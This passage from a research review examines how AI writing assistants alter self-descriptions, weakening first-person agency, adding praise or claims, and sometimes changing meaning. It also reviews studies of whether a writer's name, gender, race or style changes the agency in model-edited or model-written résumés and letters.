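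A better marker in the same study is a first-person pronoun followed directly by an action verb, as in "I walked". These phrases also became rarer (effect size −0.29). Hindsight phrases such as "looking back" became more common (+0.49), as did abstract nouns such as "realization" (+0.58). Explicit reasoning with words such as "because" declined (−0.47). Van Nuenen describes this as a move from narrating events from the inside to reflecting on them from a distance. In a self-review, the same move might turn "I renegotiated the lease" into "Looking back, the lease renegotiation was a valuable learning experience".

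This marker is flawed too, because it counts phrases per sentence. Claude split the stories into about nine more sentences on average, which lowers the rate even if every "I walked" survives. The marker also focuses on physical action and perception, so it counts "I saw", which claims very little agency, but may not count "I decided".

Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice helped, but unevenly. Across the 13 markers of style in the main analysis, the average size of the change fell by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but for first-person pronouns the improvement was only about 10–15%. The prompt almost eliminated the loss of clauses about action, shrinking the effect size from −0.31 to −0.01, but for "I" plus an action verb the effect size shrank only from −0.29 to −0.20. The rewrites therefore kept about as much action as the originals but tied less of it directly to the narrator. Van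 Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes.

To check that the rewrites kept the content, van Nuenen measured their similarity to the originals. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. These scores show that the rewrites were still about the same events, but they are weak evidence that the narrator kept the same role, since similarity scores barely reflect changes in agency.

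### Models edit essays differently from their authors

Any editor might cut a few pronouns from a rambling story, so AI edits need to be compared with human ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using essays about self-driving cars. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the essay themselves. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

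| Who revised the draft | Change in pronouns | Change in adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| The student | usually under 5% | usually under 5% |
| Models, general revision | down 40–60% | up 57–90% |
| Models, minimal edits | down 31–56% | up 40–87% |

The row for minimal edits is the most worrying for someone who wants light editing, because the models removed between a third and a half of the pronouns even though the prompt asked for necessary corrections only. The models had the expert's comments, which may have encouraged larger changes, but the students had the same comments and barely changed their pronouns.

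Asking only for grammar corrections did not reliably preserve the meaning either. When Abdulhai and colleagues compared the essays before and after these edits, the meaning had still shifted noticeably, and some edits had changed the argument. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", which made the claim more certain, and reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

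The loss of pronouns looks far larger here than the 8.6% in personal stories, but the two figures measure different things. Abdulhai and colleagues counted pronouns of every kind, so replacing "it" with "the technology" adds to the loss without changing what writers say about themselves. Their examples do include edits that removed the author's personal voice, but the totals don't show how many of the missing pronouns were "I". Genre probably matters too, because writers can leave themselves out of an essay about cars but not out of a story about their own lives. The models and prompts also differed, and no study has separated these explanations.

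The same paper reports that, in a separate experiment, extensive AI use made essays 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position. One hundred people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The figure compares those who relied on it to produce much of their text with the 45 who had no access. The increase is relative, so if 20% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

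This result is weak evidence about editing because the heavy users had a model write for them. They also chose to use it that way, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. And having no opinion about money is different from giving up credit for one's work. The result is still a reason to check whether a model has replaced a definite position with a balanced one.

The change seems to go the other way in at least one kind of writing. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that abstracts showing likely AI influence used first-person pronouns more often than other abstracts in the field, especially in 2024. Passive constructions also became clearly less common from that year. The study compares different papers rather than drafts before and after editing, so the engineers who used AI may already have preferred "we".

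Another possibility is that models move texts toward a common style, so the direction of the change depends on where the draft starts. In the stories, GPT-5.4 removed contractions from transcripts of speech but slightly increased them in written recollections, which had fewer to begin with. If the same applies to agency, a chatty biography might lose some of its "I" statements, while a résumé full of "was responsible for" might gain active verbs. Giving a model the same career history in both styles would be an easy way to test this guess.

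### Self-promotion texts gain claims

Of all these studies, the experiment in China by Koch and colleagues has the most relevant task, because its participants described themselves to an "employer" who might hire them. They wrote at least 60 words predicting their test performance and then had five minutes to revise it. The researchers offered half of them Doubao, a chatbot popular in China, with a suggested prompt.

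The researchers measured three features of each text before and after revision. A classifier estimated how positive the text was, from 0 to 1. A program used lists of Chinese words and phrases to count claims, such as statements of ability or expected success, and justifications, such as appeals to experience. The table leaves out 12 participants whose revised texts were blank or unusable.

| Feature | AI group's average before revision | Extra change with AI |
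|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| Claims | 1.49 | +1.21 |
| Justifications | 1.75 | +1.10 |

The last column is the change in the AI group minus the change in the control group, whose texts barely changed. The number of claims in the AI group rose by about 80%, from roughly 1.5 to 2.7 per text. All three differences are much too large to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that an AI model can make people sound more self-assured when they promote themselves. It also counts against the theory that models make every self-description more modest. The estimates may be a little low, since the researchers could not stop the control group from using AI, and at least 33 of its 300 members left the page during the revision.

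However, participants in this experiment were predicting a test score, so they were not making the kind of agency claims found in a cover letter, such as having led a project or shared credit with a team. The figures are also totals per text, which can rise simply because a text gets longer. And ChatGPT helped build the word lists from a sample in which half the texts were revised versions, so the lists may be especially good at picking up phrases that chatbots tend to add.

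The suggested prompt may also have affected the balance of claims. Only 69 people in the AI group said they had changed it or written their own, so the result mostly reflects one prompt and one chatbot from 2024.

### An edit can add praise and remove the doer

These results are compatible, because a text can praise its author more while giving less information about what the author did. One story in *Voice Under Revision* is an example. The narrator noticed a stranger online who seemed unhappy, messaged to ask if they were all right, and was delighted that "I just made someone's day better". In Claude's rewrite, "a small, unplanned moment of kindness" was what the stranger needed to hear. The rewrite is warmer and more literary, but the kindness replaces the narrator as the source of help. It also adds that the narrator felt "Not proud, not accomplished".

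Claude made that edit when given the prompt to preserve the writer's voice. Van Nuenen chose the examples for their large changes, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

In another example, close to a professional biography, a single edit both reduced and enlarged the speaker's role. The chief financial officer of a health insurer, who was also its chief actuary, said in a recorded conversation that "We have to make projections" of healthcare costs. Gemini wrote that pricing insurance products "requires accurately forecasting healthcare costs", which adds the flattering word "accurately" but removes the people doing the forecasting. Elsewhere in the same rewrite, Gemini changed what "we primarily do here" to "my primary focus", giving the speaker a larger role.

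An invented example shows how the studies' measures would respond. Suppose that a nurse writes this in a cover letter:

> I started the night clinic because nobody else would, and I ran it for two years.

An assistant changes it to this:

> I am a highly capable and confident leader. The launch of the night clinic and its two successful years reflect my deep commitment to patients.

| Measure | Draft | Edit |
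|---|---|---|
| Tone | neutral | positive |
| Statements of ability | 0 | 1 |
| First-person pronouns per 100 words | 12.5 | 8 |
| "I" followed directly by an action verb | 2 | 0 |
| Acts that the text clearly says the writer led | 2 | 0 |

The edit promotes the nurse more strongly by the measures Koch and colleagues used, but makes the nurse less present by those in *Voice Under Revision*. Both assessments are correct. The last row shows the loss that matters most for the application. In the draft, the nurse claims to have founded and run a clinic, whereas the edited version would also be true of a committed nurse who worked there while someone else was in charge.

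Both versions in this example have two first-person pronouns, but the edited version is longer, so the pronouns are less frequent. This is another way that a study that counts claims and a study that measures pronoun frequency can reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of edit.

No study seems to have applied both sets of measures to the same drafts. Running the pronoun measures on the Chinese texts would not settle the matter, because Chinese sentences often leave out the subject where English needs "I". A useful test would have a model edit real cover letters in one language, then compare how each letter describes the same acts before and after editing.

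### Why models might edit this way

Experiments have ruled out some simple explanations. The word "improve" in the prompt doesn't explain the changes, since van Nuenen found changes of almost the same size when the prompt said only "rewrite" (an average of 1.16 against 1.11). The pattern isn't specific to one company either, because all three models changed all 13 markers in the same direction. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, because the pattern was nearly identical when van Nuenen repeated the rewriting with less and more randomness in the models' word choice.

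The request affects how much a model softens claims. Liao and colleagues changed only the prompt and kept the paragraphs the same, so their results are good evidence that anticipating criticism causes some of the softening. But they studied finished models, so they could not tell which part of training produced this response. Anticipating criticism also cannot explain why pronouns disappear when a user asks only for a rewrite.

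The most commonly suggested explanation is preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that training a model to please people in general doesn't inherently reward it for preserving what one particular writer meant. The model may instead learn a style that most readers find convincing, with more emotion and more argument. They compare the result to clickbait. Koch and colleagues similarly expected AI edits to be positive, partly because developers tune models to seem polite and agreeable.

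The explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Abdulhai and colleagues used only models that had been through preference training, so they had no version without it for comparison. Van Nuenen lists several other possible sources, including the text models first learn from, later training to follow instructions, and the companies' default settings. Three models from different companies could easily share all of these.

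Models begin by learning to predict text, so they may drift toward typical prose, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The stories offer some support for it, since GPT-2, an older model, predicted the rewrites more easily than the originals, whichever model had produced them. But GPT-5.4 changed the markers of style the least, even though its rewrites became the most predictable, by 22.6% on the usual measure. Gemini changed the markers the most, and its rewrites became only 4.5% more predictable.

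AI judges could reinforce the habit if developers use their scores in training. Liao and colleagues had two models review rewritten paragraphs before and after removing only the unsupported qualifications. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. The models had apparently given higher scores for the caution, although some of the drop may reflect other content lost in the trimming. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score that simulated AI reviewers gave human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text.

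Besides preferring modesty, AI judges may also prefer positivity. In *LLM-REVal*, the AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers about limitations than to similar papers on other topics. The paper's speculative explanation is that the reviewers were trained toward positive answers. A judge with both preferences might favor a cover letter that sounds upbeat but makes careful claims, much like the edited version of the nurse's letter. These studies do not show whether any developer has trained a writing assistant on such scores.

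The most direct test would use a model whose developer has released versions from several stages of training. Researchers could ask each version to edit the same self-descriptions and count the claims it weakens. If the weakening first appeared after preference training, that would be strong evidence for the leading explanation. If it already appeared in the earliest version capable of following the request, the cause would have to precede preference training.

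## Whether the writer's name or stated identity changes the edit

No published study appears to have tested directly whether the writer's name changes the edit. Such a test would have a model edit each of a set of real self-descriptions under several names, and grade every agency claim before and after. The closest evidence comes from tasks in which a model wrote about someone else, summarized a résumé for a recruiter, or answered a user whose name it had been given.

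Early studies of texts about other people found that models use more agentic language for men than for women. Studies closer to real editing have found small or inconsistent differences, but most did not measure agency well.

### Letters and biographies about other people

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) made male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies by swapping names and gendered words. They asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, to write a reference letter from each version, and got 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. A classifier then labeled each sentence as agentic or communal.

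The men's letters had a higher share of agentic sentences. In one pair based on the same biography, ChatGPT wrote that the woman "is able to collaborate well with others" and that the man was "unafraid to speak his mind and challenge the status quo".

The t-statistics for this gap were 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, far too large to be due to chance. But a t-statistic grows with the number of letters, so a large one can come from a small gap. If half of ChatGPT's letters were about men and half about women, the gap in standard deviations was roughly

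$$10.47 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3014} + \frac{1}{3014}} \approx 0.27$$

The same calculation gives 0.26 for Alpaca. Both effects are small by the usual convention, but the true gap may be larger. The classifier was poor (Wan and Chang later measured its accuracy at 66.49%), and random errors hide part of a real difference.

Wan and colleagues also looked separately at sentences that the biography did not support, which matter for editing because an assistant that invents less has fewer chances to add a stereotype. The invented sentences about women were less agentic than the women's letters as a whole, which Wan and colleagues interpret as the models amplifying their bias. However, a one-sided test of whether the men's invented sentences were more agentic than the men's letters gave a p-value of 1.00, which implies that they were less agentic too. Invention seems to have lowered agency for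 both women and men, and the test doesn't show whether it widened the gap between them.

Wan and Chang's Language Agency Bias Evaluation extended this work to race. It has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for student reviews of professors. Each prompt states a person's gender and race and adds a few details, such as an occupation, but no career history. The researchers ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are now old models.

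The ratio gap measures agency as the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. The table shows the average ratio gap for men minus the average for women.

| Model | Biographies | Professor reviews | Reference letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Mistral | 10.9 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

These differences look larger than they are, because each sentence that changes from communal to agentic counts twice. In GPT-3.5's reference letters, 57.9% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 53.3% of those about women, a difference of about one sentence in a 20-sentence letter.

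Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than human writers, but their data support this clearly only for professor reviews, where the gap in human writing was 1.9 points. In human-written biographies the gap was 10.1 points, larger than in biographies by GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. For reference letters, they had no human-written set and instead used the model-written letters from the 2023 study.

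To compare more than two groups, they use the variance of the ratio gaps. The published scores are consistent with the usual formula for a sample variance:

$$V = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(G_i - \bar{G}\right)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $G_i$ is the average ratio gap for group $i$, and $\bar{G}$ is the mean of those averages. A score of zero means the model describes every group with the same level of agency. With two groups, $V$ is half the squared difference, so the 9.3-point gender difference in GPT-3.5's letters gives a score of about 43.5. Doubling the difference would quadruple the score. The score ignores direction, so it would be the same if the difference favored women.

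| Model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |
| Mistral | 52.0 | 28.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 74.1 |

The combined scores, which compare eight groups such as Black women and Asian men, are the highest for every model. Some of that increase may be noise. Splitting the 600 professor reviews into eight groups leaves about 75 in each, and averages of smaller samples vary more even when the model treats everyone alike. This chance variation raises the variance score, which is meant to measure bias, and the benchmark includes no estimate of it to subtract.

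The group averages are more convincing than the scores. Across three models, three kinds of text and four racial groups, there are 36 comparisons between men and women of the same race, and the men had the higher ratio gap in all 36. The group with the lowest agency was Black women in five of the nine combinations of model and text and Hispanic women in the other four.

The tasks in both studies were very different from editing a self-description. The models wrote about other people and supplied much of the content, and "he" or "she" indicated the person's gender throughout. A self-description uses "I", and the draft already contains the claims when the model edits it. A model that calls Kelly warm in a reference letter would not necessarily change Kelly's own "I led the project" to "I helped with the project".

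### Newer models and the gender of the reader

Newer models still match agentic or communal language to gender. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to write short persuasive messages for a user. They changed only the recipient's gender, for example from "my female coworker" to "my male coworker" in a request to swap lunch shifts.

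GPT-4o compared 150 pairs of messages, each with one to a woman and one to a man. It judged every pair in both orders and scored the difference from −3 to 3 on 19 features of persuasive language. The models tended to write more communal, affectionate and polite messages to women, and more direct and agentic ones to men. The overall difference was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1.

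This experiment varied the recipient, not the sender, so it can't show whether a woman's own claims become weaker. It suggests that a cover letter addressed to "Ms. Alvarez" might be less assertive than one addressed to "Mr. Alvarez". But the test messages were everyday requests, and nobody seems to have tested job applications.

### The same résumé under eight kinds of name

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to editing, because its models worked from a fixed résumé. The researchers built 1,073 résumés from official US descriptions of job tasks and gave each one names suggesting eight combinations of race and gender. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma) then wrote nearly a million summaries for recruiters. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant fit a real job posting. The prompt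 required neutral references to the applicant, so the summaries contained no "he" or "she".

The researchers scored the fourth sentence with Wan and Chang's agency classifier. To measure how much the scores varied by chance, they generated every summary twice under the same name and set a threshold at the difference in agency that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. They then counted how often the difference between two summaries under different names exceeded that threshold.

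For GPT-4o mini, changing the name caused large differences about as often as rerunning the model did. For the other three models, changing the name caused them more often, and some groups were involved in 1.4 to 1.8 times as many extreme differences as noise alone would produce. But changing the name didn't consistently raise or lower the agency in the summaries, so the average gaps between groups stayed small.

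In one example, Llama assessed the same applicant for a chief executive job under different names. With an Asian woman's name, the assessment included "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board", and the sentence scored 0.08 for agency on a scale from 0 to 1. With a Black man's name, it listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", and the sentence scored 0.90. The second version presents leadership as something the applicant does, not only as an ability. Many readers would probably see a smaller difference than the scores suggest.

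Of the summaries that differed greatly when the name changed, 72–88% also differed greatly when the model was rerun under the same name. Someone who swaps the name on a résumé and gets a very different summary would therefore often have gotten one without changing the name.

The study also had an unusually low noise floor. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word each time, and 77% of Gemma's same-name pairs had identical agency scores. Chat assistants usually allow more randomness, which would make any effect of the name harder to detect.

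This study used the same classifier as the Language Agency Bias Evaluation, so it is unclear why the consistent advantage for men disappeared. The fixed résumé is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Wan and colleagues also gave their models detailed source texts and still found a gap. The neutral references, the rigid format, the different models, or the use of names instead of stated gender and race may have contributed. If gendered pronouns are an important cause of the gap, it should be smaller in first-person text. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

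Inconsistent wording can still affect an applicant. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and Gemma rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, and checked how often the same résumé's ratings differed by at least two points across the eight names.

| What the model saw | GPT-4o mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the fourth sentence of the summary | 14.0% | 20.6% |
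| The full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Some of this variation is ordinary noise in the ratings. The differences between the rows suggest that a short assessment can make an applicant's chances less predictable, but that including three sentences of facts undoes most of the harm. It may therefore be riskier to have a two-line biography rewritten than a full résumé.

### German résumés that reveal the applicant's gender

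Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, studied documents that a model writes for the applicant. They paired each of 30 anonymous questionnaires, which job seekers had filled in for a German matching service, with 40 names, half male and half female. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 each turned all 1,200 combinations into German résumés with a short profile and a cover letter excerpt.

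The researchers counted agentic and communal words from published German lists and found no consistent difference between the men's and women's résumés. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) likewise found no measurable gender difference in model output under a neutral prompt. But word lists miss many agency claims, and they don't show whether the applicant led the work or supported someone who did.

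A simple classifier could nevertheless often tell whether a résumé had a man's or a woman's name. Before training it, the researchers removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with a common form, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They trained the classifier on résumés from 80% of the questionnaires, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times with different splits. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

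| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy | Word linked to women | Words linked to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | *Fachkraft* | *Fachmann/Fachfrau* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | *Fachkraft* | *Profi* |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 67.0% | *Fachkraft* | *Sport*, *ergebnisorientiert* |

The classifier relied mainly on a few near-synonyms. *Fachkraft* is a gender-neutral word for "specialist", while *Fachmann* means a male specialist and *Fachfrau* a female one. The researchers merged the two gendered words before training. Another near-synonym, *Profi*, is short for "professional".

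German usage may explain much of this result. If people say *Fachfrau* less often than *Fachmann*, *Fachkraft* is a reasonable choice for a model describing a woman. None of these words indicates who led or decided anything. Of the words in the table, only *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented") fits the stereotype of the agentic man.

High accuracy shows that the groups are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't show that one group claims less agency. A classifier could tell them apart every time from a single harmless synonym. The study shows that a name can change a model's choice of words when the qualifications are identical, which makes it more plausible that a name also affects whether the model picks stronger or weaker verbs.

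### The user's own name and stated identity

OpenAI researchers came closest to the right design in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). They took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. ChatGPT can have access to a user's name even if the draft doesn't contain it, because the user may have entered it in a profile or mentioned it in an earlier chat. At the time of the study, it had access in about 15% of chats.

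The researchers grouped the messages into 66 tasks, including creating a résumé, writing a cover letter, writing a performance review and rewriting text professionally. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses without being shown which name went with which response. It judged whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

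Such a pair can arise by chance. Suppose that a model recommends nursing half the time and medicine half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, Mary will get nursing and John medicine, and in another quarter it will be the other way around. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

$$\text{net rate} = \text{stereotypical rate} - \text{reverse rate} = 25\% - 25\% = 0$$

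The net rate for gender was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was also below 1% in each of the 66 tasks for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the highest rates were for writing stories. This is good evidence that a name rarely caused an obvious stereotype, even in older models.

It is much weaker evidence about downgrades. The judge was told to ignore minor differences, so it might have ignored a change from "led" to "helped with". Many of the résumé requests may also have asked for a new text, which leaves no draft to compare with the result.

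The researchers also used GPT-4o to look for smaller patterns in GPT-4o mini's responses. For performance reviews, it picked the response to the man's name as more formal in 52.4% of pairs and as longer in 51.6%, where 50% would mean no difference. For recommendation letters, it picked the response to the woman's name as more personal in 52.7%. A more personal tone fits the communal stereotype, but these differences are tiny, and GPT-4o detected contrasts that human raters did not. None of the patterns listed for these two tasks involves leadership or initiative.

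In another experiment, the user stated an identity instead of giving a name. The profile "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." led to more harmful stereotypes than a profile that mentioned only Canada. It also had a larger effect than the six other identities tested (three religions, two disabilities and being non-binary). Across 12 tasks, its effects followed nearly the same pattern as those of women's names (a correlation of 0.98) but were smaller. A smaller difference was to be expected because the names experiment compared women with men, while this one compared a woman with someone of unstated gender, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a name is a stronger cue than an explicit statement.

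Eloundou and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 wrote cover letters from a template and then evaluated them. The study found no significant difference in quality between groups, but this does not rule out a difference in agency, because a well-written letter can still give others credit for the applicant's work.

### One résumé edited under two names

In June 2026 Jen Horsburgh asked Gemini to clean up her résumé, then repeated the request under a man's name and described the results online. Above the Law's *Does AI Give Male Lawyers Better Resumes?* reports that Gemini wrote that "Jennifer" had "assisted with" and "collaborated on" projects that "Jeff" had "engineered" and "architected". It called the volunteer work "community service" for Jennifer and "leadership" for Jeff. Depending on what her draft said, Gemini downgraded Jennifer's role, inflated Jeff's, or did both.

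Above the Law, a legal news site, then tried something similar. It combined eight real lawyers' biographies into one fictional associate and gave the same record to Gemini in two new chats, once as Thomas and once as Vivian. The main verbs hardly differed. Both candidates "represented" and "advised" clients, and both "managed" and "supervised" junior colleagues. Other details did differ:

| Item | Thomas | Vivian |
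|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | "High-performing", with "extensive experience" | A plain account of current work |
| Pro bono work | Included | Left out |
| Moot court semifinal | Listed under "Honors" | Listed under "Activities" |
| Law school article | Cited with a short description | Cited only |
| A services agreement | No special credit | "Primary author" |
| Team managed | No size given | "A team of 12" |
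| Campus recruiting | "Interviewer" | "Lead On-Campus Interviewer" |
| Work with British lawyers | "UK co-counsel" | "Primary liaison" |

The first four differences favor Thomas and the last four favor Vivian. Gemini also described a $700 million program as a "$700" program in Vivian's version, which looks like an ordinary error. The article suggests that lawyers' biographies follow a formula that leaves a model little room to choose different verbs. If so, downgrades may be more common in fields without stock phrases, though two edits of one invented career can't establish that.

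Each comparison shows that Gemini can describe the same work much more strongly in one version than in another. "Assisted with" and "engineered" can't both be faithful to the same draft, so at least one of Horsburgh's two versions had low framing fidelity, which is a problem for the user whether or not the name caused it.

But neither comparison can show that the name was the cause. Suppose the name has no effect on Gemini's edits, which are assertive half the time and modest the other half. If 40 people tried the experiment, about ten would still get a modest version for the woman and an assertive one for the man, and they would be more likely to post about it than the 20 or so whose two versions were equally strong.

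Repeating the comparison would help. If the name had no effect, the chance that six comparisons in a row would all favor the same name is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

This calculation assumes there are no ties, and the experimenter must decide on the number of comparisons in advance and report all of them. Running each name twice would also show roughly how much the edits vary when the name stays the same. Even then, the result would apply only to one résumé and one pair of names. "Jeff" may differ from "Jennifer" in the age or social class it suggests as well as in gender, so a proper study needs many names and many drafts.

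### Race and origin

There is less evidence on race than on gender, and it is less consistent. The clearest pattern is in the reference letters in the Language Agency Bias Evaluation, where all three models used the most agentic language for White people and the least for Black people. The table shows the average ratio gaps.

| Model | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
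| Mistral | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 14.4 | 9.2 |

Results for the other texts were less uniform. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 wrote their most agentic biographies for Asian people, while Mistral wrote its least agentic biographies and professor reviews for Hispanic people. The prompts stated each person's race, which users rarely do when they ask for help with a résumé.

When only the name suggested race, Nghiem and colleagues found unstable edits but no consistent disadvantage. Hispanic and Asian names appeared often among the pairs with the largest changes in wording, but the direction of those changes differed between models. Pairs of names that suggested different races were more likely to produce a large change than pairs that suggested the same race, while a difference in name length had no effect. This suggests that the models were responding to the race the names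 implied and not just to their spelling.

The direction of bias can reverse with the task. When the models in that study rated the résumés directly, Black and Hispanic women tended to score slightly higher than other groups, and White men scored lowest. A model may therefore describe a group in less agentic language without rating that group's résumés lower, so the direction of bias in ratings is a poor predictor of its direction in edits.

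In the German study, the classifier could barely distinguish résumés with Turkish names from those with German names. Its accuracy was 50.0% for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3 8B, 52.1% for Gemini, and at most 56.6% for any version of Qwen. The word it used most often for GPT-4o mini's résumés was *Muttersprache* ("mother tongue"), typically because the résumé listed Turkish as the applicant's native language. Listing it reveals the applicant's origin but does not weaken any claim in the résumé. The classifier used single words, so it could have missed differences in how the résumés combined them.

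Eloundou and colleagues generally found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but their judge was less reliable on race. Its ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. A low rate for Hispanic names may therefore mean either that stereotypes were rare or that the judge missed them.

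Both name studies used the same list of American first names, which covers only four broad groups. Its "Asian" group includes Lakshmi, Thuy, Xiao and Yoko, so opposite effects for Indian, Vietnamese, Chinese and Japanese names could cancel out. The list has no separate group for African or Arab names. No study seems to have tested whether the edit changes when writers mention their nationality or immigration history in a draft, and no published comparison like Horsburgh's seems to have varied race or origin.

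## Whether the writer's style acts as a demographic cue

A draft without a name still contains signs of who wrote it. Demographic groups differ on average in how often they hedge, how often they write "we" instead of "I", and which dialect they use. A model that edits hedged drafts differently from direct ones will therefore treat those groups differently, even if it never infers anyone's gender or origin. Audits that change the name on a draft but keep its wording can't detect this.

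No published study appears to have measured whether a writer's style affects how often AI edits weaken their claims of agency. The closest experiments either varied the style of a request for help or had models rewrite texts by people whose backgrounds the researchers knew or could estimate.

### How closely style follows gender and language background

Tentative language is only weakly linked to gender. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies of face-to-face conversation with 3,502 participants. Women used more hedges, disclaimers, intensifiers and tag questions (such as "isn't it?"), but only by 0.23 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would speak more tentatively than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko,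 Roosta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32, a difference of about half a hedge in 300 words.

The communication researcher Nicholas Palomares of UC Davis reports in *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* that the pattern reverses on some topics, with men more tentative than women.

Because the link is so weak, even a large effect of style would produce only a small gap between women and men. Suppose a model downgrades 20% of the claims in the more tentative half of all drafts and 10% in the other half. If women's and men's writing differs as much as their speech does, about 55% of women's drafts and 45% of men's would fall in the tentative half. The model would then downgrade about 15.5% of women's claims and 14.5% of men's. Detecting that gap would take about 20,000 independent claims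 per group, even though the model would downgrade tentative writers' claims twice as often as direct writers' claims, regardless of gender.

Pronouns are an even less reliable sign of gender. Researchers often treat "I" as typical of men and "we" as typical of women, but *Emotions under Discussion* found that women used "I" more than men on Wikipedia's article talk pages. *Linguistic gender congruity differentially correlates with film and novel ratings* describes similar results for television interviews and personal ads.

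Language background can matter much more than gender. According to *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy*, Chinese scholars speaking academic English used phrases like "we assume" 889 times per million words, compared with 87 in a reference corpus. They used phrases like "I think" 76 times per million, compared with 2,126. These figures come from speech, and the two collections may cover different kinds of talk. But if a model treats "we" as a sign of shared credit, Chinese writers may lose more credit than women do.

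### The same request in two registers

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two registers. One used features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and "we", and the other used the plain, direct style they associate with men. In the first register, a request for a visa cover letter began "Could you possibly help us out". GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model then answered both versions.

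Requests in the women-associated register tended to get simpler responses, with shorter words and more readable text, mostly in emails and job applications. According to the abstract, these responses were also shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails, and it was not significant when the experiment was later repeated. The differences in complexity were small. In the repeat, words in GPT-4's job applications averaged about 5.3 letters after a women-associated request and 5.4 after a direct one.

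The measures closest to agency are those of style, which the researchers report only for GPT-4. The table gives its averages for job applications.

| Measure | Women-associated request | Direct request | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality score | 66.0 | 67.7 | Yes |
| Score for confidence and authority | 38.4 | 35.2 | No |
| Hedges per response | 1.06 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Words such as "we" and "our" per response | 1.25 | 0.64 | Yes |

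The score for confidence and authority, called "clout", did not differ significantly for emails or resignation letters either. This is evidence against the idea that a tentative request makes the model write a timid letter. But the score is based only on the balance of confident and tentative words, so it measures certainty more than agency.

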